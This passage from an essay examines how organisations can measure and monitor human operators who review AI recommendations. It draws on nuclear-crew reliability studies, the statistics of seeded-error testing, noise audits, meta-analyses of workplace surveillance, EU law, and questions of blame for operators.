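The *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), led by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared the predictions from 14 human reliability analyses, produced by 13 teams, with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance did not know the predictions.

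The researchers designed easy and difficult versions of the same two accidents. In one, a tube bursts in a *steam generator*, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew eventually has to cool the reactor by opening relief valves and pumping in water. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* lists how many crews failed each task. Three pairs of results show the effect of the conditions most clearly.

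| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a backup valve closed within five minutes | Indicator shows the leaking valve as open | 0 of 7 |
| Order a backup valve closed within five minutes | Indicator wrongly shows the leaking valve as closed | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | Standard accident | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | A steam pipe also breaks and radiation readings fail | 7 of 14 |
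| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Gauges work | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Two of three level gauges stick above the limit for action | 7 of 10 |

(For the standard tube accident, the NRC's summary says that every crew succeeded, so one of the two sources has miscounted or used a different criterion.)

Half of the crews saw a correct indication for the valve and half saw a wrong one. That single difference separated complete success from complete failure. Anyone who had scored only the crews with the wrong indication would have thought them incompetent. The result illustrates Hollnagel, Woods and Dekker's argument well.

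But the same table shows that failure under stated conditions can be measured. A pump's failure rate varies with temperature and load, and engineers still call the rate under given conditions a property of the pump. A crew's failure rate can be a property in the same sense.

Predicting that rate was much harder. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, predictions differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the tube accident and about 10 for the loss of water. Analysts generally recognised the hardest tasks as difficult, but many underestimated how often crews would fail them. Some analysts gave fairly similar failure probabilities to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated failure, so a regulator could not simply choose a cautious one.

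The story-based methods often anticipated what crews did. Their probability estimates were not reliably better, because analysts had no dependable way to derive them from a good story.

All seven crews that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling started it within the next 25 minutes. Many of the analysts had also wrongly assumed that missing the deadline would make a crew more likely to fail again. The crews had new information because the situation had changed, and the usual calculation largely left this out.

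*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison on an American plant's training simulator, with nine teams of analysts and four methods. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Their predictions agreed better with each other, usually to within a factor of about 10 to 30, although two outliers stretched the range to a factor of about 1,000 for the easiest task. Only four crews took part. All four failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two tasks with results.

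At least two teams used each method, so the researchers could check whether differences came from the method or the analyst, and they found that both contributed. According to the NRC's full account of the study, teams using the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons. One team might expect a crew to misread the situation, while another might expect it to understand the problem but make mistakes in responding. An employer would fix the first problem with a better display and the second with practice, so an accurate number could still lead to the wrong remedy.

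These results are a good reason not to calculate a claims officer's error rate from a table of multipliers, but a much weaker reason not to measure it. Several methods missed an influence on the crews because it was not on their list, and an insurer's list for its officers would probably have gaps too. The insurer can measure the rate without a complete list by seeding errors into ordinary work, because the actual queue and screen affect the result whether or not anyone has thought of them.

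The argument from the situation is also partly compatible with Hardoon's view. He says that safety is a property of the whole control loop, and the three safety researchers also want people to look beyond the individual. The argument is still a reason not to keep a score under one person's name as if it would apply equally at another desk. The simulator studies measured crews, not individuals, and differences in how crew members shared tasks and passed on information affected the results.

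### People who change when someone measures them

Scoring people's performance can change how they perform. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, develops this argument through a study of how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. Schools moved money towards whatever counted in the ranking, and some manipulated the figures they reported. The paper also argues that rankings changed what people thought a good law school was. On this account, a measure doesn't record a property that was already there, because people reorganise their work around it.

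A claims officer could respond to seeded errors in at least three ways. Her employer wants her to read every claim more carefully because any of them could be a test. But she might instead learn to recognise the tests, or concentrate on the kinds of mistake that count towards her score and pay less attention to, say, a customer's unusual explanation.

The effect of recognising tests is easy to calculate. If she recognises a share *r* of the seeded errors as tests and catches all of those, and she catches a share *d* of all other errors, then

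score = r + (1 − r)·d

With r = 40 per cent and d = 50 per cent, her score is 70 per cent. The insurer would overestimate the share of real errors she catches by 20 percentage points, and the gap could grow as she saw more tests.

Reactivity makes a score useless only if the score stops reflecting how well the officer does the work. An employer can check for this by occasionally planting an unfamiliar type of error. If the officer catches 70 per cent of the usual planted errors and 50 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, the usual score is inflated. Knowing about the scoring doesn't by itself make the score useless, since airport screeners knew that the system was scoring them and their scores still tracked their results in covert tests.

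If the officer simply reads more carefully, her score measures how she works while the insurer is testing her. That is fine as long as the testing continues, but the insurer could not stop testing after six months and keep quoting the old figure.

Espeland and Sauder's deeper point is harder to answer. Suppose that after two years everyone at the insurer understands "good officer" to mean someone who catches seeded errors. A second test of error detection would not reveal what officers have stopped doing, because it measures the same narrow part of the job, and its designers would not think to test for work they have forgotten to value. The insurer would have to look at other evidence, such as complaints or a detailed review of a few ordinary claims.

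Analysts can also adapt to a measure. In the Halden study, some teams predicted the second accident better than the first after they had seen and discussed the first set of results. The NRC suggests that they may have learned to produce the kind of analysis the study scored. The second accident may also have suited their methods better.

### How many errors it takes to show a low miss rate

If a single missed error could kill someone, a detection rate of 80 per cent is not very reassuring, and an employer might want evidence that an operator misses fewer than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 errors. According to the argument from rarity, nobody can ever collect enough evidence about one person to show this.

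Suppose an operator misses a share *m* of wrong outputs, and each case is independent of the others. Her chance of catching all of *n* errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below 1 per cent, the test must be long enough that somebody with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would get through it without a miss at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

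n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so she has to catch 299 errors in a row. For a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the miss rate.

The last column below assumes that the employer seeds nothing, that the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and that somebody eventually identifies every error.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if she misses none | Errors needed if she misses one | Ordinary cases needed if she misses none |
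|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 299,500 |

An officer who handles 200 claims a day would need about 150 working days to see 29,900 cases and about six years to see 299,500, by which time she would probably be using a different model.

Seeding makes this faster. With six seeded errors a day, she would see 299 in about 50 working days and 2,995 in about 500. But a perfect run is hard even for an officer who deserves to pass. An officer with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would catch 299 errors in a row only 22 per cent of the time. Even one with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about a quarter of the time.

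The argument from rarity is therefore correct about very high reliability. A company that claims one named person misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors is almost certainly not basing the claim on tests of that person. If its assurance case depends on such a figure, the company should look for a design that doesn't require it, such as one that limits what a single approval can do.

Poor performance is much easier to detect. An officer who catches only half of the errors has a less than 1 per cent chance of catching 16 or more out of 20, so a 20-case test with a standard of 80 per cent would almost certainly expose her. For the reactor crews, seven failures in seven attempts show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate under those conditions is above 65 per cent, whereas no failures in seven attempts show only that it is below about 35 per cent. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions*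 makes a similar point about its own data, where the plausible failure rates for tasks that no crew failed span about three orders of magnitude.

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections were far below 99 per cent. The physicians caught 58 per cent of errors when their AI had failed completely, and a test of ordinary length can find a problem of that size. Rarity matters most for organisations whose operators are already very good, and few have shown that theirs are.

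Pooling officers' results can help a little with the strictest requirements. If 50 officers each catch 60 seeded errors without a miss, the employer has 3,000 clean cases, enough to show that the *average* miss rate is below 0.1 per cent if their misses are independent. But each officer's 60 clean cases show only that her miss rate is below about 5 per cent.

All of these calculations assume that the test errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If they are easier, even an impressive result on three thousand cases would provide very little evidence of how well operators catch real errors.

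### Judgements that have no right answer

A detection rate requires a fact about whether the AI was wrong, and in some work there may be no such fact. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the idea in *The Model of Rules* (1967) with a sergeant who has to choose men for a patrol. If he is ordered to take the five most experienced, the choice may be difficult, but he can get it wrong. If he is ordered to take any five he likes, he has discretion in a stronger sense, because the order sets no standard that his choice could fail to meet.

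Many operators seem to be in the second position at least sometimes. A caseworker may have to decide which of two deserving families gets help first. If the AI recommends one and she picks the other, an examiner could not score either choice as a mistake.

A tester can still check whether different people given the same case reach the same decision. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend this test, which they call a *noise audit*, in *Noise* (2021). Noise is variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In the audit, several of an organisation's professionals independently decide the same set of cases. The organisation can then measure how much their answers differ without knowing which answers are right.

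One audit, at an insurance company, compared pairs of employees by dividing the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. The median difference was 55 per cent for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43 per cent for claims adjusters. Executives had typically expected about 10 per cent. A 43 per cent difference would mean, for example, that one adjuster valued a small claim at 240 dollars and another valued it at 372.

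Noise is only one part of error, as they stress. For numerical judgements with a true value,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose a claim is really worth 300 dollars. In one team, all five officers value it at 200. In another, they value it at 240, 270, 300, 330 and 360. The first team has no noise, but its bias is −100, so its mean squared error is 10,000. The second team has no bias and a noise of about 42, so its mean squared error is 1,800. An auditor who looked only at consistency would prefer the first team, which underpays every customer by a third.

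AI advice makes this trap more dangerous. If every officer sees the same recommendation before deciding, their answers will probably move closer together whether the recommendation is good or bad. A company could install a faulty model and see the noise in its officers' decisions fall. To catch this, it would need to run the audit both with and without the AI, and compare both sets of answers with the true value wherever there is one.

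Regulators recently tried a noise audit on themselves. In *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026), experienced NRC officials read invented scenarios, some inspired by real events, and made two kinds of decision. Ten officials chose what sort of inspection should follow an event. They all agreed on the two low-risk scenarios but split 56 to 44 per cent on the borderline one. Thirteen officials, most of them the same people, rated the safety significance of inspection findings as green, white, yellow or red, in increasing order of seriousness. They disagreed even on low-risk scenarios, splitting 58 to 42 per cent between green and white in one and evenly in another.

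If each scenario has one correct colour, these splits mean that at least 42 per cent of the officials were wrong about the first scenario and at least half about the second, whichever colour was right. A noise audit can therefore establish a minimum error rate without identifying which answers are wrong. It can't establish a maximum, since everyone who agreed could be wrong.

The officials could reply that there was no single correct colour. The paper acknowledges this possibility, citing research on expert intuition according to which experienced people notice features that a procedure leaves out, so some variation reflects skill. It also gives an example in which it would be sensible to treat two plants differently even though their failures have the same calculated risk, because the faulty generator at one of them is a type that many other plants also use. But everyone in the audit read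 the same scenario about the same plant, so that explanation doesn't account for the disagreement.

The study was small, and one expert decided which responses the agency would have expected. By that standard, about 96 per cent of the inspection decisions were acceptable, compared with 64 per cent of the significance ratings. The real process also includes discussion, more information and a panel vote. Averaging four independent judgements halves the noise but leaves shared bias unchanged, so the paper recommends that officials form their own views before they meet.

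Even when nobody can say which answer is right, the disagreement matters to the person affected. A family whose help depends on which caseworker opens the file has reason to complain about the process. So a decision without a right answer can still be assessed, although no detection rate can be reported for it.

Dworkin made a related point about the sergeant: even a free choice can be stupid, malicious or careless. An employer can check whether a caseworker opened the file, noticed that the AI had confused two families, and gave a reason that fits the facts. Failing to do any of these is an error in the ordinary sense. Many decisions that look purely discretionary probably contain several such errors, along with a choice that no test can score. A caseworker's low score for missing facts should not be treated as a judgement on how she made that choice.

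### Managing people and holding them responsible

In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes to other people. When someone treads on your hand, you may resent it, ask for an apology or forgive her. Strawson called these responses *reactive attitudes*. When you respond in these ways, you treat her as a participant in a relationship who can answer for what she did. You can instead take the *objective attitude* and see her as somebody to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", as a doctor might see a patient with severe delusions. You can still be kind to her, but you don't argue with her or blame her.

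The most interesting argument from critics of operator monitoring is that companies seem to treat operators inconsistently. A company that expects its officer to miss 20 per cent of errors, and adjusts her shifts to keep the figure there, is treating her misses as malfunctions of a component. If one of those misses harms a customer, the same company will want to hold her responsible as an agent. She may notice this and stop thinking of the decision as hers.

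Strawson thought the two attitudes were opposed but not mutually exclusive. He pointed out that people can take the objective attitude to a normal adult for a while, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity. Parents constantly combine the two, because they train a child and gradually come to hold her responsible. He found it hard to imagine a life with only the objective attitude.

Licensed professions also combine system management with personal accountability. A reactor operator takes an annual test and gets more training if she does badly, but she also holds a personal licence and is accountable for breaking its conditions. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The regulator treats honest mistakes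 mainly as information about the system, but holds pilots responsible for deliberate violations.

This also resembles Strawson's distinction between two kinds of excuse. "She didn't know" removes resentment for one act but leaves the person fully responsible in general. "She isn't herself" suggests that we should not, for now, treat her as responsible at all. A claims officer who passed a seeded error because the summary hid the exclusion has an excuse of the first kind. Her employer should fix the summary, and can do so without thinking less of her as a professional.

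The comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot understands the standards of her profession, which its members helped to write, and she can challenge the loss of her licence. A claims officer may be scored by software against a threshold her employer chose, with nobody willing to explain her score. The professions show that measurement and responsibility are compatible, but a particular scheme of measurement may still fail to respect both. An employer could easily test its staff without giving them the right to respond to the results.

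Treating the officer as an agent also has practical value. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* reports that some reactor operators followed their written procedures so literally that they waited for conditions to worsen to the reading at which they were told to act. In the difficult version of the second accident, the stuck gauges would never have shown the water level reaching that limit. A crew that waited for it would have waited indefinitely, and anyone scoring crews on compliance would have rated that failure highly.

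An operator who departs from her specification, unlike a pump that does so, has not necessarily failed, because she may have understood the situation better than the people who wrote it. Somebody therefore has to ask her why she did it before her employer counts the departure as an error. This requirement is perhaps the most important part of the argument from agency that survives. Crossing a threshold can trigger a conversation, an extra check or a temporary change of duties, but it can't by itself establish that she did anything wrong. Whether monitoring also damages her dignity or privacy is a separate question, since an employer who listens to her explanation may still watch her too closely.

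### The same arguments applied to AI models

Hardoon's critics usually assume that a model *does* have measurable properties. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two different scores for one model on the same benchmark. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another.

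The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Changing the harness affected the score more than increasing the model's reasoning effort. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

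OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a jump similar to Astra's for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting retained the model's reasoning between steps, and the other summarized old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard set-up.

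Both are right because they have different purposes. Someone comparing two models should test them in the same harness, while someone who wants to know how well a model will work in a product should test it in that product's harness. An insurer that tests its officers has the same choice. Giving them the same cases on the same screen makes the comparison fairer, but the insurer needs to test them with its own screen and queue to find out how many errors reach customers.

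The argument from the situation therefore applies to models as well as people, yet nobody concludes from Astra's two scores that testing models is pointless. The lack of a right answer also affects both. If no fact settles which family deserves help first, neither the model's recommendation nor the caseworker's choice can be correct or incorrect.

Reactivity takes a different form in AI models. A finished model does not try harder because its job is at risk, but its developer may change the set-up or the training after a disappointing score, as OpenAI did with its two settings. Such a change may improve the model in actual use or only raise its test score. A tester can also restore a saved model to exactly the same state and repeat the test, which is impossible with an officer because she remembers the first one.

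Showing that a failure is rare takes the same number of tests for a person as for a model, but testing people takes far more work. A company can run a model on 2,995 prepared errors in an afternoon, and the result applies to every copy that uses the same settings. With officers, the company has to repeat the test for each person it hires. Equal requirements for people and models would therefore often demand evidence about people that is impractical to collect.

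Only the argument from agency clearly applies to people and not to models. If Nemo's fraud agent fell below its threshold, Allianz could withdraw it that afternoon, but the company would owe a claims officer who fell below hers an explanation of the result and a chance to dispute it.

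## What monitoring does to the people monitored

Most claims officers would stay above the threshold and so never need to dispute a score, but they would still work under the scoring every day. An employer therefore has to consider how monitoring affects officers who do their jobs adequately, in addition to what it reveals about poor performers.

### Performance and stress

Psychologists use the term *electronic performance monitoring* for any technology that records and analyses how people work, from call recording to keystroke counters. Two large meta-analyses published in 2022 found no sign that it improves performance, which is what employers usually hope it will do.

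*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence of better performance under monitoring, but more stress whatever form the monitoring took. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples and reached much the same conclusion.

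| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker felt more stress than about 59 per cent of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people live with it for hours a day over many years.

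Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting the employer's resources, humiliating colleagues and working less than agreed. Siegel and colleagues suspect that staff retaliate because they see monitoring as a sign of distrust. But employers with more misconduct may also monitor more, which would produce the same correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour.

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory sessions may be too short and their consequences too trivial for participants to worry about their scores. But simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor and may be stressful even without monitoring, which could also explain the difference. Most of the field studies did not assign monitoring randomly, so they can't fully separate these explanations.

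The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a broader review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral.

Most of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined took place in call centres or laboratories, and in one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. These tasks are very different from a claims officer's job of checking an AI's recommendations. The meta-analyses are good evidence against monitoring officers to make them try harder, but weaker evidence against seeded cases, which improved detection in Becker's experiments. An insurer may also need to measure its officers even if the measurement doesn't change how they work.

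### Monitoring that changed behaviour

Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand hygiene in hospitals because they considered hand cleaning a single, well-defined behaviour. Monitoring seems to work better for such behaviour. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that used badges and sensors to record whether each staff member cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose substantially at first, then slowly declined, and fell below its original level after the monitoring stopped.

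Some staff may have come to clean their hands because they were being monitored. If claims officers reacted the same way, an insurer that tested them with planted errors for a year and then stopped could leave them less careful than before the tests began. It should keep testing at a low rate, or at least measure the effect of stopping.

Monitoring can also improve compliance with a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours, but more likely to crash. Perhaps drivers who could no longer work extra hours drove faster to finish in time. A claims officer with a detection target and an unchanged daily quota might similarly rush her ordinary claims.

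The article also reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with the help of headbands that track brainwaves. The company may also have changed its shifts or equipment, so it is hard to tell how much the headbands helped without a comparison with similar mines.

How an employer ends monitoring can also affect performance. In an experiment with remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why. It didn't fall when the employer told them they had earned this freedom through their results. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, which appears to be the source of this account, randomly assigned both the surveillance and the justification for it, so the difference probably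 comes from the explanation, which costs an employer almost nothing.

### Feedback and discipline

Two very different programmes can use the same seeded case. When a claims officer misses a planted exclusion, one programme might show her the clause and delete the result, while the other might add the result to a file that her manager reads before deciding on her bonus.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), an earlier version of their work with 73 samples, Ravid, White and colleagues distinguish types of monitoring by the purpose the employer communicates. *Developmental* monitoring gives people feedback to learn from and typically carries no reward or punishment. Monitoring for *appraisal* compares people with each other and holds them accountable for the result. The table gives correlations for each purpose, with the number of samples in brackets.

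| Stated purpose | Task performance | Attitudes to work | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, preventing losses, profit | 0.08 (11) | −0.20 (9) | 0.15 (10) |
| Development and training | No estimate | 0.20 (3) | No studies |
| Administration and safety | 0.20 (10) | 0.05 (3) | 0.16 (4) |
| None given | −0.05 (8) | −0.27 (3) | 0.19 (6) |

The results favour monitoring for feedback over monitoring for discipline, but there is very little evidence on developmental monitoring. The only figure in that row has a 95 per cent interval from −0.26 to 0.61, which includes zero, and nobody had measured whether developmental monitoring causes stress. The safety results look encouraging for a programme like threat image projection, although the larger 2022 analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The paper describes stress as significantly higher for every purpose, but the interval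 for safety, from −0.04 to 0.37, also includes zero.

Feedback may not make monitoring less stressful. In Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, where monitoring generally had no effect on stress, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. The gap could therefore reflect the difference between laboratories and workplaces rather than an effect of feedback.

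Some older evidence suggests that feedback helps performance. In a meta-analysis, Carroll (2006) found that monitoring used to give feedback was positively related to performance. In a field study in *The Invisible Eye?*, employees did better on measures of call quality when less time passed between assessments.

A promise that scores are "for development" is only as reliable as the controls on who can see them. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarizes a study in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. When managers had access to the data, participants felt that monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept the system. The workplaces were imagined, but the results suggest limiting managers' access, which an employer can build into the software rather than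 only promise in a policy.

### What workers report

Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German companies (391 according to the text, 365 according to the abstract). Trade-union staff and consultants to works councils, which represent employees inside a company, helped write the questions about monitoring. Workers who reported more kinds of monitoring also reported more stress.

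The researchers expected this relationship to be weaker where workers saw the monitoring as developmental, where supervisors consulted them, or where the works council had more influence. They found none of these effects, though with an average of about 13 workers per company, the survey could easily have missed moderate ones. The results still give reason not to assume that a developmental purpose and some consultation will remove the stress of monitoring.

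Other surveys have similar findings. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers in which those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy. WorldatWork's *How Workplace Surveillance Impacts Job Performance* (2025) reports a poll of 1,000 US workers in which one in nine said they had quit a job because of excessive monitoring, but the poll deserves less weight because it came from Zety, a careers website. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, a study of software that allocates, schedules and monitors work, describes earlier evidence on health as fragmented and limited by its methods, though most of it links such software to less autonomy, faster work and poorer well-being.

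Loss of autonomy is a particular problem for operators, because their job is to disagree with the machine when it is wrong. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) observes that software which monitors, evaluates and sanctions staff leaves some with much less discretion than others. An employer could monitor its operators so closely that they stop using the judgement it is trying to measure.

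Equitable Growth (2024) warns that employers can use automated monitoring to discipline workers who try to organise. A record of an officer's location, messages and breaks would be much more useful for this than a record of the planted errors she caught. Unions therefore have a reason to bargain over what an employer collects as well as whether it monitors at all.

This difference also matters for dignity. In *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, a review of 398 articles, Ball found that employers now monitor everything from physiology and location to task performance and reputation. Ravid and colleagues classify monitoring people's thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive and monitoring their task performance as the least. Monitoring with seeded cases requires only the officer's decisions on claims, which she already makes for her employer.

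Tests with invented claims involve some deception, because the insurer passes them off as real. An officer could reasonably resent this if she discovered it by accident. It seems a fair compromise to tell officers in advance that there will be tests but not when, as airports do with screeners.

### Limits in European law

Some ways of monitoring operators are already illegal in the EU. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. For example, an insurer could not normally use software to detect which of its claims officers sound angry on calls.

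Recital 18 of the Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Hardoon's proposed fatigue monitoring therefore falls outside the ban on emotion recognition, and an employer wouldn't need the safety exception to use it. A camera marketed as measuring "engagement" is harder to classify, since a vendor could describe its output as either a physical state or an emotion. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices limit "safety" to the protection of life and health, so preventing fraudulent payouts would not qualify.

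The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, decide on their promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Workers can also demand an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. These duties start in December 2027, like the other high-risk duties for employment.

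A seeded-case programme can run without AI. Software that compares an officer's answers with an answer key, following fixed rules that people wrote, probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A model that infers from mouse movements who has stopped paying attention almost certainly falls within it. An employer that wants explainable scores and fewer legal duties should prefer the answer key.

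Data-protection law applies to both. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer needs a specific purpose and a lawful basis for collecting the scores, and may collect only what that purpose requires. An officer's consent is rarely enough, because she can't freely refuse her employer. Systematic monitoring often requires a formal assessment of the risks to staff. EU countries can also add stricter rules for employment. In Germany, companies must involve the works council when they introduce a monitoring system, and the council can block certain changes.

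Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the courts treated the automated score as the decision even though a person nominally acted on it. An employer that scores its operators could have the same problem. If a supervisor dismisses every officer whom the software rates as inadequate, the dismissals may count as automated decisions even though she signs them.

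### Who oversees the monitor

An AI that evaluates claims officers is high-risk under the Act, so it will itself need human oversight. The supervisor who reads its alerts is then also an operator, and she may trust it too much. Requiring an AI monitor for every operator would therefore create an endless chain of oversight, because each monitor would need another operator.

The law requires a competent person to oversee the AI monitor, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor that overseer with more AI. The overseer's manager can review her work in the ordinary way, which doesn't create a new high-risk system.

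Suppose an insurer has 200 officers, ten of whom miss far too many errors. Every six months, an AI monitor flags 80 per cent of these weak officers and 5 per cent of the adequate ones. It therefore flags eight weak officers and nine or ten adequate ones. More than half of the flags are wrong, so a supervisor who approved them all would do real harm.

But she is much less likely to develop automation bias than the claims officers she supervises. She has only about 18 flags to consider in six months, whereas each officer considers 200 recommendations a day. She can spend an afternoon on each flag and has more information than the officers do. The officer concerned will also be eager to point out any mistakes.

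Complaints won't reveal the two weak officers the monitor missed, since nobody appeals a good score. The insurer can look for them by giving prepared cases to a random sample of unflagged officers. Experts would have to check the answers, but only once per case. Remaining disputes can go to a works council, a regulator or a court. These institutions make mistakes too, but they hear both sides and don't work through a long queue of mostly correct recommendations. The regress can reasonably stop when checks are rare enough for people to do them slowly and the affected person can object.

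### Scores and blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system may absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it.

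In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes how social workers who use predictive software can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Chiodo and colleagues overlook that settlement when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, but their concern about scapegoating doesn't depend on who bore the civil liability.

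One classification divides oversight failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Automation bias and fatigue belong to the human group, while too little time to react and too little power to intervene belong to the workflow. A detection rate doesn't distinguish between these groups, because a missed error looks the same in the record whatever caused it. But the record carries the operator's name, so it is easiest to blame that person.

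The way a company divides the work affects this too. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In an "endpoint action", a person makes one decision after the machine has finished its work. In an "involved interaction", the machine requests the person's input repeatedly along the way. They prefer the last arrangement because the repeated requests reveal more about how the machine reaches its result, but it also makes it hard to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a failure.

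Nemo's claims officer makes the final decision, so she is easy to blame for a payout even if the agents' summary misled her. A personal score could make this unfairness worse, because after a harmful mistake the insurer could use the score to show that she had a history of missing errors.

The same records can also help clear an officer of blame, if they include her working conditions. In the invented figures below, she and her average colleague each receive 120 seeded errors, some on days with a short queue and some on days with a long one.

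| | Caught with a short queue | Caught with a long queue | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Average colleague | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |

With a threshold of 70 per cent, the officer fails and her colleague passes, although they perform equally well in the same conditions. Her total is lower only because she worked more of the busy days. The remedy is a shorter queue or a fairer rota. If the insurer had these figures and changed nothing, it would find it much harder to blame her for an error she missed on a busy day.

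This defence works only if the insurer records the length of the queue and lets her see the comparison. Her GDPR right to a copy of her own data would probably not let her find out that her colleagues also miss half of the errors on busy days. Companies may prefer not to collect such figures, because they could prove that the company knew about a problem. A rule that requires operator scores should therefore also require data on workload and interface.

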